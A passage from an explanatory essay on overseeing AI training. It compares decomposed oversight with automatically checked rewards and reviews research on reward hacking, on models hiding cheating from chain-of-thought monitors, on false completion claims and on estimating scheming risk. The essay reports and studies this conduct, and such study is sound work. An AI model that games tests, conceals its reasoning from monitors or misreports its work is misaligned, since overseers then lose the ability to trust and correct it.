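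A developer can run the inspection as an occasional test or make its result part of the training signal. An occasional test may come too late, after the model has learned to hide. A training signal discourages deception from the start and makes the model more likely to pass, but it also rewards internal workings that only look harmless. Since real inspections would take a lot of resources, Hubinger suggested training a less demanding approximation to use between them, which gives the policy another imperfect measure to exploit. In his exchange with Dai, he considered making transparency a condition that the model must satisfy instead of a score to maximise. He rejected the idea because he expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need to push strongly towards it.

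### When the reasoning becomes part of the reward

Reasoning models allow a cruder kind of inspection, since much of their working is in text, and developers have already met Hubinger's dilemma there. Suppose the bus policy writes in its reasoning that the cheap charger will ruin batteries in damp depots but that the low price will make the report look better. An overseer reads this and lowers the grade. The policy can earn the grade back by choosing another charger, or by keeping the same one and leaving out the sentence. If the overseer can't detect the problem from the report alone, both changes raise the reward equally, and training reinforces whichever the policy happens to try. Leaving out a sentence is a small change, and it also works for every other fault the overseer can see only in the reasoning.

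In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. Its reasoning often contained the plan. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. The team then made this monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this pressure reduced cheating and improved the model. With more, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means accepting a model that cheats more openly.

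In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders are not given the chain of thought. This removes the direct reward for innocent-looking reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues showed that penalising only the final output can also make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write clean outputs may start to write clean reasoning too. Clean reasoning also makes a clean output more likely, because the output follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both.

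A decomposed overseer that follows this practice has to grade without the policy's reasoning, which is the text it could most usefully check. It can't give one call the passage where the policy compared chargers and ask whether the comparison was honest. For the agent that plans the whole switch to electric buses, the overseer can still use the tool calls, files and finished plan to check whether step 700 overloads the grid connection. But it can't see the reasoning that would show whether the agent noticed an overload and carried on anyway.

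The developer can require the policy to justify its choices in the report, so that the tree can grade the justifications. DeepSeek's prover does something similar when it assesses its own proof. But this trains the policy to write justifications that pass the tree's checks, and these need not be the reasons for its choices. The tree can show that there is a good case for the charger, which is often what the city needs to know, but not why the policy chose it.

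A tree could still read the ungraded reasoning at length during audits without affecting the policy, as long as the findings stay out of training. If the developer retrains the model each time an audit finds an incriminating passage, and releases the first version that passes, the audits select for reasoning that looks innocent, though far more weakly than a reward on every output would.

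## Where is decomposed oversight still needed when most rewards are checked automatically?

A developer avoids many of these problems when a program can check the policy's output. Suppose a city's timetable software shows the wrong day for buses that leave after midnight, and the policy has to fix it. A test runs the repaired software and checks the day shown for the 00:10 bus. The policy earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails, and nobody has to read the code. In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's answer with a known one or check a proof written in a formal language. Rewards computed this way are called *verifiable rewards*, and they have produced most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming.

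### Why tests replaced trees for code and mathematics

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such tasks for Alibaba's coding models. A program finds a fix for a reported bug in a public project and separates the repair from the accompanying tests. It restores the project to its state before the fix, then confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The programmers who wrote the tests have already done the human part of the supervision, so the team can produce these tasks in large numbers.

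Running a test takes no model calls, so the cost ratio k is small, and the developer can test every output instead of training a reward model on a sample. (It does take time. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), running tests is still an important bottleneck in training agents.)

The check also doesn't have to become more capable as the policy does. Someone who could never have repaired the timetable software can still run the test, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the patch. A patch that works for reasons no engineer understands still passes. Christiano's dilemma about actions that work for hidden reasons therefore doesn't arise, as long as passing the test is the same as doing the job. So developers with a good supply of tests had little reason to build a decomposed overseer.

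### Wrong work that passes

Passing the test is often not the same as doing the job. A patch that shows the right day only for the 00:10 bus would pass, which is a *false positive*. In a *false negative*, correct work fails the test, so training discourages it.

The Qwen Team found tasks whose instructions were a few words long or referred to a private chat. Some tests checked something unrelated to the instructions, and some expected a spelling mistake from the original code. The team used a model to explore each task and decide whether its instructions were clear and its tests matched them. The model's best F1 score was 95% for judging clarity but only 81% for judging the match. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer can easily mistake a broken test for a hard problem. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks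 and left the third about the same.

A policy can also find ways to pass the automatic checks without doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *reward hacking* as a model converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In the Qwen Team's training data, 4.3% of attempts retrieved something that contained the solution. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team responded with a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward when they match a known shortcut. A reviewing model samples new attempts throughout training and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

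| Average over three sets of programming tasks | Without the monitor (%) | With the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to measure the result, so any shortcut missing from its list counts as honest behavior. Even so, a team with an automatic reward for every task needed something to read the trajectories.

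*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a similar finding by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### How often current models cheat

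*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes some of the highest rates of cheating and false claims. Its figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These rates probably overstate cheating on ordinary work, because an impossible task leaves a model no honest way to pass.

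The AI security company Gray Swan maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The figures below are from late 2026. Those for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models come from *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
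| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The low figures show that training on tests doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But they describe finished models, after developers have worked to remove the cheating. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. The Astra system card also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

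Training on rewards seems to teach models to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *SpecBench* (2026), that work showed that reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more, since Rogero cites studies with conflicting results.

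Cheating also depends on the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents based on six leading models were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Agents also copied one another. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer, not to steal the answers.

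Adding more tests may not help much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found that a model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, while hidden tests added little.

### Qualities that no test measures

A web page can run without errors and still be ugly or confusing. The Qwen Team graded web pages with rubrics averaging about 26 items. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. The judge may therefore be good enough to choose between models, but its scores are a noisy reward for a single page. Judges that looked at code and screenshots also led the policy to write longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of a browser clicking through the page avoided this and gave better results.

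For everyday programming work, the team used users' reactions as the training signal. A model labelled more than 535,000 rounds of conversation between engineers at the team's company and a coding assistant, according to whether the user's reply showed approval. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks. The labels are close to what users want, but they miss faults that users don't notice.

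The Qwen Team compares verifiers by whether they can run at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and whether they withstand a policy trained against them. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture little of the intent. Model judges also scale well and capture more of it, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers capture the intent and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them. A decomposed overseer is meant to provide something like expert review at scale, so it is most useful where tests miss most of the user's intent.

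### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues sort tasks by how well anyone can judge the results. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, verifiable success, and an answer that experts reliably agree on. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. In the nineteenth century, for instance, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected them, but this took decades and required a way to find out that they were wrong.

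The institute's paper considers a case where waiting for such a correction isn't safe. A developer plans to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. The agents' work leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Training the agents on human approval doesn't solve this, because approval isn't reliable evidence of correctness on these tasks, and the agents' remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.

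### Hoping that the skill transfers

One way to train agents for such work is *generalisation*, where the developer trains them on tasks that are easier to supervise and relies on the skill carrying over. In its broadest form, this means continuing reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks, most of them verifiable. Bowkis and colleagues trace this idea to an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

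There is a good case that skills learned on automatically checked tasks carry over to work such as literature reviews. To succeed at thousands of kinds of task, a policy has to learn to notice contradictions, test its assumptions and abandon approaches that fail, and a good literature review needs the same skills. Learning to do the work may also be easier than learning the weaknesses of many different graders. Developers are already broadening this training, so the method requires no extra effort.

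Supporters of broad transfer point out that models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can supervise writing reliably, so models probably learned it from direct feedback on similar tasks. I think their reply removes the best evidence for broad transfer but doesn't show that transfer won't happen. METR's disappointing experience with evaluations designed by models does count against transfer, though.

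A developer can also choose the easier task more deliberately. For example, to get a model to design experiments that reveal dishonesty in other models, the developer might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests as a *training proxy*. Predicting them well could require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict something else. A deeper problem is that a developer who can't judge the designed experiments can't measure whether the skill transferred. The developer then needs either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether it did, or a better way to judge the experiments.

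### Objections to splitting the task

*Scalable oversight* aims for that better judgement. Selecting and training judges or structuring expert deliberation would help, but Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is too limited for these measures to be enough. Decomposition is a more ambitious approach. It needs no theory of how skills transfer, because the developer trains and tests the model on the task that matters. A debate may also expose a bad assessment by examining the one claim it depends on.

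The institute's researchers have two objections to the existing protocols. One is that some subtasks still require contested judgement. Suppose an assessment relies on an experiment with a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately gave a fault so they could study it. One leaf is to judge how relevant that experiment is to whether the new model is scheming. Experts may disagree, yet the protocols assume that one person can answer each leaf correctly, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment.

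This objection limits decomposition but doesn't rule it out. Splitting a task still helps if people can judge each piece better than the whole. Nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The other objection is that the protocols combine the pieces in a way that doesn't suit safety assessments. In a standard debate, the claim follows logically from its subclaims, so settling the subclaims settles the claim. Each piece of a safety assessment gives only a probability, and the uncertainties are correlated.

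### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they may all assume that one theory of how AI agents behave, the persona selection model, is correct. If it is wrong, all ten may fail together.

Some illustrative numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper reports a test that a harmless model passes 90% of the time and a scheming model passes 30% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the assumption behind a test is false, and then a scheming model also passes 90% of the time. A scheming model's overall chance of passing one test is therefore

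0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

A harmless model's chance is 0.9, so one passed test favours harmlessness by a factor of 0.9/0.36, or 2.5. If every paper relies on its own assumption, ten passes multiply to a factor of 2.5¹⁰, about 9,500. If they all rely on the same one, a scheming model's chance of passing all ten is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, for a harmless model. The factor is then only 10.

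| Papers reporting a pass | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

A hundred more papers based on the same assumption would leave the risk at 9.1%, because they can't provide evidence about whether the assumption is true. If a decomposition tree gave each paper to a separate checker, every checker could correctly assign its paper a factor of 2.5, and the tree could still underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 900 when it multiplied the results. Keeping the contexts separate protects each checker from misleading cues, but it also prevents any one checker from noticing that the papers share an assumption.

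The overseer can add a question about shared assumptions, which works if somebody thinks to ask about the right one. Comparing papers in pairs isn't enough, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. A tree could also rely on a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest adopting Bayesian networks, which safety engineers use to map how uncertain claims depend on one another. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have less to check, but the new studies could make the same assumption as the original research.

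The claim that no existing protocol handles this seems to me slightly too strong, because in prover-estimator debate the estimator gives the dependencies between subclaims. But nobody has shown that a trained estimator gets them right, and in the one attempt to train the whole protocol, it learned little.

### Train on a cheap proxy, check with the costly protocol

In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues note that a developer with a working oversight protocol wouldn't strictly need a training proxy. They suggest it may still be more efficient to train on the proxy and use the protocol only to verify that the skill has transferred.

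Suppose a developer wants a policy that writes sound bus reports, and trains it on questions with known answers, such as the running costs of fleets whose accounts it hasn't seen. The trained policy then writes reports on new cities, and the 161-call tree checks 300 of them. This takes 48,300 calls, whereas grading 10,000 training reports would take 1.61 million. If all 300 pass and the tree makes no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports are faulty.

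This arrangement also removes much of the pressure on the overseer, because the policy never trains on the tree's verdicts and so isn't rewarded for finding the tree's blind spots. Like any audit, the check can still miss rare disasters, and retraining the policy until it passes selects for reports that the tree approves. The check can also be no better than the protocol, so the objections about judgement and correlation still apply.

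A developer can test the protocol on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts judge the work with and without the protocol, and the developer compares their verdicts with the experts' to see whether the protocol helped. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, because their results are known but the model can't have memorised them.

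### Which signal can judge which task

| Task | Kind | Best signal today | What goes unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Crisp | A proof checker if the proof is formal, otherwise a trained verifier model | Whether a formal statement means what its author intended |
| A patch | Mostly crisp | Tests, plus a monitor that reads the agent's actions | Readability, and needs that nobody wrote a test for |
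| A literature review | Fuzzy | Claim checks and rubrics | Missing studies, and true claims that mislead when combined |
| A forecast of what a public policy will do | Hard to supervise until the results arrive | The eventual outcome | Nearly everything in the meantime |
| A safety assessment | Hard to supervise | None for the whole, though people and programs can check parts | How the parts combine |

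Decomposed oversight probably helps most with literature reviews at present. Many of the subquestions are easy to judge, such as whether a study exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the agent opened it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that verification often limits research agents more than capability does. According to the survey, a reward has to establish that the record matches what the agent did and that the evidence supports the agent's claims, and decomposition can check both. Separate calls could also each search one part of the field for missing studies, though they can't prove that nothing is missing.

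A forecast can be checked automatically once the outcome is known, so a developer can train a model on questions about recent events it hasn't seen. These questions are a good proxy for predicting next year's bus ridership, but a weaker one for predicting a subsidy's effects over 20 years. Even after 20 years, the city won't see what would have happened without the subsidy. A decomposition tree could check the forecast's sources and arithmetic, but how much weight to give each consideration would remain a matter of judgement.

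In a safety assessment, a decomposition tree can check whether each experiment ran as described and whether its statistics are correct. These checks are useful because an error in one experiment can undermine the conclusion. But the final probability still depends on someone's estimate of how the experiments' weaknesses are related, and there is no reliable signal yet for training a model to make that estimate.
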